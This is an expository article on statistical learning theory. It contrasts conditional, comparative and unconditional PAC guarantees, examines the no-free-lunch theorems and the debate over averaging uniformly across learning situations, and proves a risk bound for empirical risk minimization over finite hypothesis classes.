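# Learning guarantees relative to a model: what it means for a learning algorithm to be optimal given its assumptions

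## The learning problem and three kinds of guarantee

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can generalize from examples. Its central results are learning guarantees, which are theorems that a certain algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably return a rule with few errors on new cases. The theory underlies much of the analysis of machine learning, and philosophers read it as a modern treatment of the old question of what justifies an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

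Two groups of results in learning theory look hard to reconcile. Theorists have proved that empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses from a suitable collection of rules the one with the fewest errors on the examples, is a good method. But the "no-free-lunch" theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly in some situation where another does well. David Wolpert, who proved early versions in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, ask how there can be a learning theory at all if no algorithm has a formal justification. They answer that the positive theorems are relative to a model, meaning a set of assumptions that the user supplies before the data come in. Whether that removes the conflict depends on exactly what the theorems guarantee.

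### The setting

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with a newcomer to an island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from color and softness which ones are tasty. Each papaya, described by those two features, is an instance, and the set of all possible instances is X. The label is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty, so the task is binary classification. The newcomer tastes m papayas to get a training sample S, a list of m labeled instances.

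The sample is drawn from an unknown probability distribution D over pairs of an instance and a label. D determines how common each kind of papaya is and how likely a papaya of that kind is to be tasty. That likelihood can be anything from 0 to 1, so two papayas with the same color and softness can taste different. The theory allows D, the learning situation, to be any such distribution, but it assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each papaya, in the sample or in the future, is drawn independently from the same D.

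A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a label to every instance. Its risk is the probability that it mislabels a new draw from D, and its empirical error is the fraction of the sample that it mislabels:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{|\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}|}{m}.$$

The goal is a hypothesis with low risk, but the learner can compute only the empirical error, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that half of all papayas are tasty and that no two have exactly the same color and softness. One hypothesis gives each papaya in the sample the label the newcomer found for it and labels every other papaya "not tasty". Its empirical error is zero, but its risk is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

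The usual remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H before seeing any data and to choose only from it. For the papayas, H might contain every rule that marks off a rectangle in the color-softness plane and labels the fruit inside it tasty. This restriction gives the learner an inductive bias. Gordon and Desjardins, in a survey of the subject, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the observed instances. A hypothesis class is one form of inductive model. Others include a prior probability distribution and a pool of predictors.

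No guarantee can be certain, because a sample can be misleading. If 70 percent of papayas are tasty, the chance that the first three are all bad is 2.7 percent. For the first ten it is about six in a million, which is still not zero. A guarantee therefore has a confidence 1−δ, where δ is the probability of drawing a misleading sample, and an accuracy ε, because even a representative sample leaves out some of the detail of D. This is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The probability is over the draw of the sample. Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that such a guarantee concerns the reliability of the method and, strictly speaking, implies nothing about the particular hypothesis the method returns.

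### Two sources of error

Write ĥ for the hypothesis that the learner ends up with. Its risk splits into two parts:

$$L_D(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h\in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L_D(\hat h) - \min_{h\in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The split is trivial as algebra, but the two parts behave very differently. Take a simplified island with only four sorts of papaya, all equally common (the numbers are invented):

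| Sort of papaya | Chance of being tasty |
|---|---|
| Green and firm | 10% |
| Green and soft | 80% |
| Orange and firm | 80% |
| Orange and soft | 90% |

Let H consist of the four hypotheses that predict whether a papaya is tasty from its color alone. Calling orange papayas tasty and green ones not tasty has a risk of 0.30, the lowest in the class. Calling every papaya tasty has a risk of 0.35, calling none tasty 0.65, and calling only the green ones tasty 0.70.

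Suppose the learner uses ERM and the sample includes ten green papayas. Since 45 percent of green papayas are tasty, the chance that six or more of the ten are tasty is about 26 percent. If that happens, ERM labels green papayas tasty. It almost surely labels orange ones tasty too, so the learner calls every papaya tasty. Its risk of 0.35 then consists of an approximation error of 0.30 and an estimation error of 0.05. More data makes this estimation error less likely, with the chance falling to about 13 percent for a hundred green papayas and to less than 0.1 percent for a thousand. The approximation error stays at 0.30 regardless of sample size.

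Part of that 0.30 is unavoidable. The Bayes optimal predictor, which gives each sort of papaya its more probable label under D, is still wrong 15 percent of the time, and no classifier has lower risk. Some authors exclude this risk from the approximation error, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include it, as does the formula above.

A richer class would lower the approximation error. If H held all sixteen ways of labeling the four sorts, its best member would be the Bayes optimal predictor. But the learner would then have to get four majorities right instead of two, from the same number of papayas, which tends to raise the estimation error. This is known as the bias-complexity trade-off.

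### Three guarantees

The three guarantees below have the same form: there are an algorithm A and a sample-size function m(ε, δ) such that, for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, a certain bound on the risk of A(S) holds with probability at least 1−δ whenever the sample has at least m(ε, δ) examples. The required sample size may depend on ε, δ and the model, but not on D. The learner does not know D, so if the required size depended on D, the learner could not tell when it had enough data.

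The unconditional guarantee is the one a newcomer would ask for. For every D,

$$L_D(A(S)) \leq \inf_{\text{all } h} L_D(h) + \varepsilon,$$

where h ranges over all classifiers whatsoever. On the simplified island, with ε at 0.05, the learner's risk would have to be 0.20 or less. When there are infinitely many possible instances, no algorithm meets this demand, for reasons that the no-free-lunch theorems make precise.

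The conditional guarantee is much more modest, since it covers only situations in which the model is correct. For every D in which some hypothesis in H has zero risk,

$$L_D(A(S)) \leq \varepsilon.$$

This is realizable learning, the form in which Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. The condition is severe, because the recorded features must determine the label completely, by a rule that belongs to H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that anyone could be sure that a rectangle fully determines which papayas are tasty. On the simplified island, no classifier has zero risk, so the conditional guarantee does not limit the learner's errors there.

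The comparative guarantee drops the condition and lowers the target. For every D,

$$L_D(A(S)) \leq \min_{h\in H} L_D(h) + \varepsilon.$$

This is agnostic learning. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) traces the model to David Haussler's 1992 work and to *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994), which explains that the name refers to the algorithm's designer giving up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation. The guarantee covers only estimation error. On the island, with ε at 0.05, the learner's risk must be no more than 0.35. A learner that calls every papaya tasty just meets that bound, even though it mislabels more than a third of the fruit.

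The conditional and comparative guarantees are both model-relative, but H plays a different role in each. Kearns and colleagues distinguish an "assumption class", which contains the distributions that the learner treats as possible, from a "touchstone class", which contains the functions against which the learner is measured. In the conditional guarantee, H both limits the possible distributions and sets the standard for the learner, while in the comparative guarantee it only sets the standard. Their own agnostic model still assumed that some function, however complicated, fixes the labels, whereas the textbook version above allows any D. They also gave strong evidence that agnostic learning is computationally intractable even for some rather simple classes. All three guarantees as stated here leave out computing time.

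So the comparative guarantee holds whether or not the model is any good, but its usefulness depends on the model. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the best hypothesis in the class might still not be very good. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, anyone who adopts a class in effect assumes that at least one of its members has a risk well below 1/2, small enough to be useful. That assumption is far weaker than realizability, but it is still an assumption about the world, and the theorem does not support it.

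### How the guarantees are related

An algorithm that satisfies the comparative guarantee for H also satisfies the conditional one. If some hypothesis in H has zero risk under D, the minimum on the right-hand side of the comparative bound is zero, so the bound becomes "risk at most ε", with the same algorithm and sample size.

The converse fails for individual algorithms. Consider a learner that returns a color-only hypothesis with no errors on the sample if there is one, and otherwise calls every papaya "not tasty". When the model is correct, there is always an error-free hypothesis and the learner does well. On the simplified island, with a sample of twenty, the chance that any of the four hypotheses fits perfectly is less than one in a thousand. The learner therefore almost always falls back on its default, which has a risk of 0.65 when a risk of 0.30 was achievable, and a larger sample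 makes this even more likely. The converse does hold for classes in binary classification, where a class is learnable in the realizable sense exactly when it is learnable in the agnostic sense. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* gives the standard reason, that the VC dimension of a class, a measure of its richness, determines whether it is learnable in either sense. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) presents the two as cases of one requirement, that the learner compete with the best hypothesis in H.

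The unconditional guarantee is the comparative guarantee with H taken to be the class of all classifiers, since the best risk in H is then the lowest risk that any classifier could reach. Sterkenburg uses this to restate the no-free-lunch result as the claim that the class of all classifiers is not learnable. With only four sorts of papaya, the class is learnable, because a newcomer who tastes enough of each sort will get as close to a risk of 0.15 as desired. It becomes unlearnable when there are too many possible instances for any sample to cover.

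A comparative guarantee for a large class implies one for every smaller class inside it, provided the learner may return hypotheses from outside the smaller class. At one extreme, H contains a single hypothesis. The learner returns it without looking at any data, so the estimation error is zero and the guarantee holds trivially. At the other extreme, H contains every hypothesis, and the guarantee would be valuable, but no algorithm can meet it.

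A model can also be good enough without being correct. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses the term "Bayes-realizable" for situations where the best risk in H equals the lowest risk of any classifier, whether or not that risk is zero. If only 20 percent of soft green papayas were tasty, the color rule would be wrong 15 percent of the time and no other rule would do better. A comparative guarantee is then as good as an unconditional one, but there is no assurance in advance that a situation is Bayes-realizable.

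### What every guarantee presupposes

All three guarantees assume i.i.d. data, so even the unconditional one, had it been attainable, would have rested on an assumption. Kearns and colleagues tried to remove as many assumptions as they could, but they expressly kept the independence of the examples. The bound also concerns risk only under the distribution D that produced the sample. If next season's papayas come from a different distribution, the theorem is still true but does not apply to them. Sterkenburg reports disagreement over how often the i.i.d. assumption is realistic. There is also the question of whether it is itself an inductive assumption, which belongs with the justification of these guarantees.

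The loss function is also a choice. The risk defined above counts all mistakes equally. Suppose instead that buying a bad papaya counts ten times as much as passing up a good one. Then the best of the four color-only hypotheses is the one that labels no papaya tasty, which ranked third when all mistakes counted equally. A guarantee of coming close to the best hypothesis in H is therefore relative to the chosen loss function, which may not match the learner's actual goals.

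The choice of features may matter more than the choice of hypothesis class. "All classifiers" means all functions of the features the learner has recorded. If the newcomer had recorded color but not softness, he could distinguish only two sorts of papaya, green ones that are tasty 45 percent of the time and orange ones that are tasty 85 percent of the time. The lowest possible risk would then be 0.30 instead of 0.15. With only two sorts to learn about, the newcomer could fully satisfy the unconditional guarantee and still be wrong about twice as often as someone who had also recorded softness.

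## Why no algorithm does well in every situation

A sample does not logically determine the labels of instances outside it. However a learner predicts those labels, there is a possible situation in which its predictions are wrong. The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical versions of this old observation. Some of them compare algorithms by averaging over all learning situations, and that average has caused most of the controversy about the theorems. Others don't use the average and support a weaker conclusion that is much harder to dispute.

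### Counting the possibilities

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts beforehand whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule consists of one prediction for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible past) and four for the third. That makes seven binary choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Every rule has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one.

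We can see why by fixing a rule and choosing any pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit. The rule's first prediction is fixed, so if it was a hit, we know what the first bowl was. The first bowl determines the rule's second prediction, and since that was a miss, we know what the second bowl was. The third bowl follows in the same way, so each of the eight patterns corresponds to exactly one history. One pattern has no misses, three have one miss, three have two, and one has three.

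Here are the mistakes of two of the 128 rules. The constant rule always predicts T. The switching rule predicts N until the first bad bowl appears, and T from then on.

| History | Mistakes of the constant rule | Mistakes of the switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 |
| TTN | 1 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 1 |
| TNN | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 0 |
| NTN | 2 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 3 | 2 |

Both columns add up to 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, which is what random guessing would give on average. Forecasting probabilities instead does not help. If we count the probability given to the wrong outcome as the error, the average error is still 1/2. Cautious forecasts only make very good and very bad results rarer.

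The same thing happens in classification. Suppose that three yes-or-no features (temperature, color and smell) fully determine whether a bowl is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labelings fit these data, one for each way of labeling the two untried kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two kinds, both predictions are right under one of the four labelings, exactly one is right under two, and neither is right under the fourth. If the four labelings count equally, predicting that an untried kind is bad does no better than predicting that it is good, even after six bad bowls.

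Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n instances, k possible labels and m instances observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign any given label to any given unseen instance. In their example, a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and we have observed that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, equally many send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on all functions will therefore still give each value a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data.

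### The Wolpert-Schaffer theorem

David Wolpert, and independently worded but with reference to Wolpert's work, Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, extended this reasoning to labels that the features do not fully determine. Let X be finite, and let U be the uniform distribution over learning situations D. Write L_{D∖S} for the off-training-set risk, the probability of mislabeling a new draw from D given that it is not in the sample. Then for every algorithm A and every sample size m smaller than the number of instances,

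$$\mathbf{E}_{D\sim U}\,\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}\big[L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Let p be the probability that an unseen instance x has label 1. A classifier that labels x with 1 is wrong with probability 1−p, and one that labels it with 0 is wrong with probability p. Under the uniform distribution, high and low values of p are equally likely, and the labels of other instances give no information about p. So either label has an average risk of 1/2. In the original versions, instances may have any frequencies, and the uniform average is only over the ways of labeling them.

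Algorithms tie only on unseen instances. Suppose the eight kinds of bowl are equally common and the learner has tried six of them. Averaged over all 256 labelings, an algorithm that remembers the six labels has an ordinary risk of 1/8, however it labels the other two kinds. An algorithm that ignores the data and labels everything "not tasty" has an average risk of 1/2. This advantage disappears as the number of instances grows, because remembering a thousand labels barely lowers the risk if there are a billion kinds of bowl.

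Wolpert (1996) concluded in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that even when the empirical error is low, the VC dimension small and the sample large, one cannot infer that the off-training-set error is probably small. For example, an algorithm might always return the same hypothesis h and be given a sample of a thousand examples from a vastly larger domain. Learning theory correctly predicts that the empirical error of h will probably be close to its risk. But if all labelings of the domain are weighted equally, the risk of h is close to 1/2 in nearly all of them. So if h fits all thousand examples, the sample is almost certainly a fluke, and the expected error on the remaining instances is still 1/2. The guarantee from learning theory still holds, because it covers the method and not the particular hypothesis it returns.

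### The dispute over the uniform average

Wolpert's summary was that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this reading, even ERM ties with a method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample. He also wrote that algorithm A beats algorithm B in just as many situations as B beats A, "appropriately weighted". The weighting is needed because two algorithms can have the same average without winning equally often. In the table above, the switching rule makes fewer mistakes than the constant rule in four histories and more in only two, but the constant rule catches up because it makes three fewer mistakes when every bowl is tasty.

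Others objected to the weighting. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept that Schaffer's law is true. But the law sums performance over all possible targets regardless of how probable they are, and they argue that such a sum is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". In such a universe, every unseen label is a fair coin toss however much one has observed, so no algorithm can learn anything and all of them do equally well.

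Under a different weighting, some learners can do much better than others. If we spread half of the total weight equally over the 256 labelings and split the other half evenly between "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", then after six bad bowls, a learner that expects another bad one has an expected error of about 1.5 percent on the untried kinds, compared with about 98.5 percent for a learner that expects a good one. Some non-uniform weightings still give every algorithm an average error of 1/2. For example, if we give equal weight to the labelings with an even number of tasty kinds and none to the rest, then after six kinds have been tried, each of the other two is still equally likely to be good or bad, although knowing seven kinds would determine the last. Rao and colleagues show that performance balances out only under a certain symmetry, and they see no a priori reason to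 expect that symmetry in our universe.

Wolpert answered that someone who abandons the uniform weighting could just as well choose one that favors A as one that favors B. A and B tie again when averaged over all possible priors, or weightings of the situations, so he called the uniform case the average case. He held that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior suits that algorithm.

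Averaging uniformly over all priors leads back to the original theorem. An algorithm's expected error under a prior is the sum of its errors in the individual situations, weighted by the prior, and averaging uniformly over priors makes those weights equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reply that one can raise the same worry about a uniform average over priors as about a uniform average over situations.

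Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that Wolpert's critics conceded too much. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which further testing of physical theories might reveal. Wolpert never denied that some algorithms do better in the real world. He asked for a formal justification, and critics who propose a nonuniform prior take on the burden of justifying it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden belongs to Wolpert, because his claim that algorithms are equivalent depends on the uniform average.

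They ask, more fundamentally, why there should be any probability distribution over learning situations, since the standard framework has only one unknown D. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, the uniform choice needs an argument, and philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that logic singles it out. If they are physical chances, as some of Wolpert's remarks suggest, the process that generates learning situations with those chances needs explaining. The uniform choice is also not neutral. Over infinite sequences of binary outcomes, it gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate and in which both outcomes have a long-run frequency of 1/2, so anyone who believes in it is certain in advance that the world has no pattern to find.

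Wolpert's most recent statement, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021; journal version 2023), avoids much of this criticism. He calls the theorems "a mathematical tool" and denies that they assume anything about the status of the uniform prior. He now writes that the "main message" is the result about averages over priors. He also describes off-training-set error as an analytic device, neither the right nor the wrong measure of performance. He emphasizes that the theorems allow "free lunches" when one compares two algorithms head to head, situation by situation, as in the table. But he still concludes that, without assumptions, no learning algorithm has an advantage over any other.

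The paper was a response to a book by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who had read Wolpert as giving the uniform prior a privileged status. Wolpert in turn thought Schurz favored a prior that is uniform over frequencies instead. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answered that his account depends on no particular prior, so by the end of the exchange neither of them was defending one.

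Even if the uniform average is only a tool, it supports one useful inference. If A has a lower expected off-training-set error than B under some prior, then B must have the lower error under some other prior, because their averages over all priors are equal. This holds whether or not there is reason to weight the priors equally. It shows that neither algorithm is better under every prior, but not that the two are equivalent.

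Wolpert is also right that merely observing that the world is not uniformly random gives no reason to choose any particular algorithm. One has to say in what way it is not random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) do so in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They say that real problems disproportionately produce data of low complexity, meaning data with a short description, while almost all uniformly sampled datasets have high complexity. The claim about uniform sampling follows from counting, since there are far fewer short descriptions than datasets. In any fixed language of zeros and ones, fewer than one labeling in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the plain list of its labels. The claim about real problems is empirical, so it is not the formal justification that Wolpert asked for.

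Ebtekar and colleagues also consider whether we can learn from past problems which kinds of problem to expect. They apply their count one level up, treating the complete answer to each problem as a single observation. Whatever the answers so far, each candidate for the next answer occurs in equally many of the remaining possibilities. Past problems therefore do not logically determine the next one, so a method for learning a bias must already have some bias. The count again gives equal weight to all possibilities, so it is open to the same objection if one reads it as a claim about what to expect.

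### A theorem that needs no average

The no-free-lunch theorem in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is about the worst case. Let A be any algorithm for binary classification, and let the sample size m be at most half the number of instances in X. Then there are a distribution D and a labeling f such that f has zero risk under D but

$$\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}[L_D(A(S))] \geq \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

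An algorithm that always returns f would have zero risk in the same situation. Risk here has its ordinary meaning again, so A's correct predictions on examples it has memorized count in full.

The proof uses a set C of 2m instances. There are T = 2^(2m) ways to label C, which we call f₁, …, f_T. For each f_i, let D_i be the situation in which all instances in C are equally common and f_i gives their labels. We need to show that A does badly in at least one of these T situations.

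There are k = (2m)^m possible sequences of m instances from C, all equally likely. Write S_j^i for the j-th sequence with the labels given by f_i. The largest of a set of numbers is at least as large as their average, and the average is at least as large as the smallest. Therefore

$$\max_i \mathbf{E}_{S\sim D_i^m}[L_{D_i}(A(S))] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{D_i}(A(S_j^i)) \;\geq\; \min_j \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L_{D_i}(A(S_j^i)).$$

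It is now enough to show that for any one sequence of instances, the average risk over all T labelings is at least 1/4.

Fix such a sequence. It contains at most m different instances, so at least m of the 2m instances in C are missing from it. Let v be one of the missing instances, and sort the T labelings into pairs that differ only in the label of v. Both labelings in a pair produce the same labeled sample, so A returns the same hypothesis for both, and that hypothesis is wrong about v under exactly one of them. A is therefore wrong about v under half of all T labelings. This is true of every missing instance, and the missing instances make up at least half of C, so the average risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

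The proof averages uniformly over labelings only to show that a bad situation exists. It does not require the labelings to be equally probable in practice. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia shorten the argument by drawing the labeling at random. The label of an unseen instance is then independent of the hypothesis, and if the expected risk over random labelings is at least 1/4, some labeling must have a risk at least that high.

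For example, suppose that on the island with four sorts of papaya, the sort now completely determines the taste. A newcomer tastes two papayas, remembers the results and assumes that any sort not yet tasted is bad. If all four sorts are good, the newcomer is wrong about exactly the untasted sorts. Each sort has a probability of (3/4)² = 9/16 of going untasted, so the expected risk is 9/16. Someone who assumes that all papayas are good has a risk of 0 on this island, but a risk of 1 on an island where they are all bad.

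A bound on the expected risk does not yet tell us how likely a bad result is. Let q be the probability that the risk of A(S) is at least 1/8. The risk never exceeds 1, and with probability 1−q it is below 1/8, so

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \leq \mathbf{E}[L_D(A(S))] \leq q\cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad q \geq \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

In the textbook's version of the theorem, the risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes the theorem so that a computer can check it.

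No algorithm can have the unconditional guarantee on an infinite domain. The guarantee would require some sample size m to be enough for, say, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Whatever m is, the domain contains more than 2m instances, so there is a situation in which some labeling has zero risk but the algorithm's risk exceeds 0.1 with probability at least 1/7, which is more than δ. This situation depends on both the algorithm and m, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that eventually does well in every situation, as long as no sample size known in advance is enough for all of them.

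The 1/4 comes from letting the sample cover up to half of C. If the domain has at least k times as many instances as the sample, for a whole number k ≥ 2, the same argument gives an expected risk of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). This is 0.45 for k = 10 and 0.495 for k = 100, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The argument treats all instances in C as equally common, which is rarely true of real data. If a few instances account for most of the probability, a modest sample will cover them, and the learner can do well by memorizing them. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for distributions whose Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, has an upper limit. Uneven data can make the problem easier, but they do not by themselves make a universal learner possible.

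### Sequences without end

In the theorems so far, the learner has a finite sample. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) studies learners that have unlimited time. The learner sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and predicts each bit from the earlier bits. It succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, which is a generous standard because even a million early mistakes do no harm. The setup has no probability distribution over sequences, so the results don't depend on a choice of how to average over them.

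Even so, every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a method succeeds on a sequence, there is a last mistake, and every later bit is the one the method predicts. The initial segment up to that mistake therefore determines the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite segments, so the method succeeds on at most countably many sequences, while the set of all sequences is uncountable.

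Each method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", a method that reverses its every prediction. The twin is eventually always wrong on any sequence where the original is eventually always right, so it succeeds only where the original fails.

Some methods are still better than others, as Belot's "better-but-no-best" results show. Take any method M and a sequence σ on which it fails. Define a new method that predicts the next bit of σ as long as the data agree with σ, and does whatever M would do as soon as they differ. The new method makes no mistakes on σ. Every other sequence differs from σ at some point, after which the new method makes the same predictions as M, so it succeeds wherever M does. It is therefore strictly better than M. Since we can improve every method in this way, none is best. When both the learner and Nature have to follow computable rules, σ must be computable too,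 and a diagonal argument due to Hilary Putnam shows how to construct such a σ for any computable M.

Even under a weaker standard of success, every method fails on most sequences, in a topological sense. Suppose that a learner may make infinitely many mistakes, provided that their share of all predictions goes to zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so Belot compares the two sets with a topological notion of size. Imagine two players who build an infinite sequence by taking turns to append a finite string of any length. A set is "meagre" exactly if the second player can always force the sequence to end up outside it. Here the second player can do so by appending, on each turn, enough bits that go against the method's predictions to make at least half of all predictions so far wrong. So the sequences on which the method succeeds form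 a meagre set. Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities.

Topologists treat the members of a meagre set as extremely rare, but a meagre set can still have a high probability. For example, the sequences in which zeros and ones each have a long-run frequency of 1/2 form a meagre set, yet tossing a fair coin forever produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's comparisons of size therefore give no more reason to expect failure in practice than the uniform average does. The evil twins and the improved methods do not depend on any notion of size.

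### Bias without equivalence

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw from this a conclusion that doesn't require weighting situations. For every data-only algorithm, meaning a function from data alone to a hypothesis or prediction, there is a learning situation in which it does not do well but another data-only algorithm does. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, and in some situations where learning was possible, this bias favors the wrong generalizations. This is true even if the algorithm's designer never intended to build in any assumptions.

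Whether the statement is true depends on the learning problem and on what counts as doing well. For example, it is false for the four sorts of papaya once the sample is large enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it is also false in Wolpert's own setting if we make the uniform distribution part of the problem. There is then only one situation, in which nobody can learn, and all algorithms do equally well in it.

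Some algorithms are still better than others, even though none does well in every situation. Each of Belot's improved methods succeeds wherever the original does and on at least one more sequence. The same kind of improvement is possible in classification when the features determine the label. If a learner sometimes contradicts labels it has seen, correcting those predictions and changing nothing else never raises its risk, and in some situations lowers it. A given algorithm may also do well on the problem at hand. The theorem establishes that each algorithm does badly in some situation, but whether the learner is in that situation depends on the world.

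ERM with a fixed hypothesis class is a data-only algorithm, so in some situations it does badly while another algorithm would make no errors. But if the sample is large enough for a comparative guarantee to hold, ERM can do badly only where every hypothesis in the class does badly, apart from the occasional misleading sample. This guarantee is compatible with every theorem above.

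## What empirical risk minimization guarantees relative to a class

ERM provably does badly only where every hypothesis in its class does badly, and the proof is short for finite classes. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns, one with the lowest empirical error in H. The results below hold however the user breaks ties.

ERM uses empirical error as a stand-in for risk. This is safe for a single hypothesis h chosen before the data come in. Each example is then an independent trial in which h errs with probability L_D(h), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed error rate is likely to stray:

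$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\leq 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 examples, the chance of a difference above 0.03 is at most about 1 in 4,000.

But ERM chooses ĥ after seeing the data, so its low empirical error can be due to luck. Suppose H contains 1,000 hypotheses that guess labels independently, each with a risk of 1/2. The chance that a given one labels ten papayas correctly is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62 percent. ERM would then return a hypothesis with zero empirical error and a risk of 1/2. A guarantee for ERM therefore has to account for the chance that at least one hypothesis in the class fits the data by luck.

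### A bound for finite classes

Let H be finite, and let h* be a hypothesis with the lowest risk in H. For every D and every sample size m,

$$\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}[L_D(\hat h)]\;\leq\; L_D(h^*)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}}.$$

Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive this from Hoeffding's lemma, which states that if a random variable V has mean zero and takes values in an interval of length 1, then E[e^(ηV)] ≤ e^(η²/8) for every η > 0.

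For each h in H, let Δ_h = L_D(h) − L_S(h), the amount by which the empirical error of h understates its risk. Then mΔ_h is a sum of m independent terms, one for each example. The term is L_D(h) − 1 if h mislabels the example and L_D(h) if it does not, so it has mean zero and its two possible values are 1 apart. The lemma applies to each term, and because the terms are independent, we can multiply the m bounds:

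$$\mathbf{E}\big[e^{\eta m\Delta_h}\big]\leq e^{m\eta^2/8}.$$

This holds for any h chosen in advance. Which hypothesis ERM returns depends on the sample, but it is always a member of H. So e^(ηmΔ_ĥ) is one of the terms in the sum of e^(ηmΔ_h) over all h in H. All these terms are positive, so none of them exceeds the sum:

$$\mathbf{E}\big[e^{\eta m\Delta_{\hat h}}\big]\;\leq\;\sum_{h\in H}\mathbf{E}\big[e^{\eta m\Delta_h}\big]\;\leq\;|H|\,e^{m\eta^2/8}.$$

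Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version of the proof has an extra step here, which equates the expectation of a maximum with the maximum of the expectations. These are not always equal. If we toss two fair coins and count heads as 1 and tails as 0, the larger result is 3/4 on average, while each coin averages 1/2. The step is unnecessary because the sum bounds the maximum directly.

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the expected value of a variable is at most the expected value of e raised to that variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηm therefore gives

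$$\mathbf{E}[\Delta_{\hat h}]\leq\frac{\ln|H|}{\eta m}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left-hand side does not contain η, so we can choose the η that minimizes the right-hand side. For a class of two or more hypotheses, this η is √(8 ln|H|/m), and the right-hand side becomes √(ln|H|/(2m)).

Up to this point, ĥ could have been the result of any method of choosing from H. For ERM in particular, L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*) on every sample. And since h* does not depend on the sample, its expected empirical error is exactly its risk. Hence

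$$\mathbf{E}[L_D(\hat h)]=\mathbf{E}[L_S(\hat h)]+\mathbf{E}[\Delta_{\hat h}]\leq L_D(h^*)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}},$$

which completes the proof.

For 1,000 hypotheses and 5,000 examples, the square root is 0.026. The example of the thousand guessers shows that this bound on Δ_ĥ is fairly tight. On 5,000 papayas, the luckiest guesser will have an empirical error of about 0.477 on average, 0.023 below its risk. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a million hypotheses would raise it only to 0.037. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

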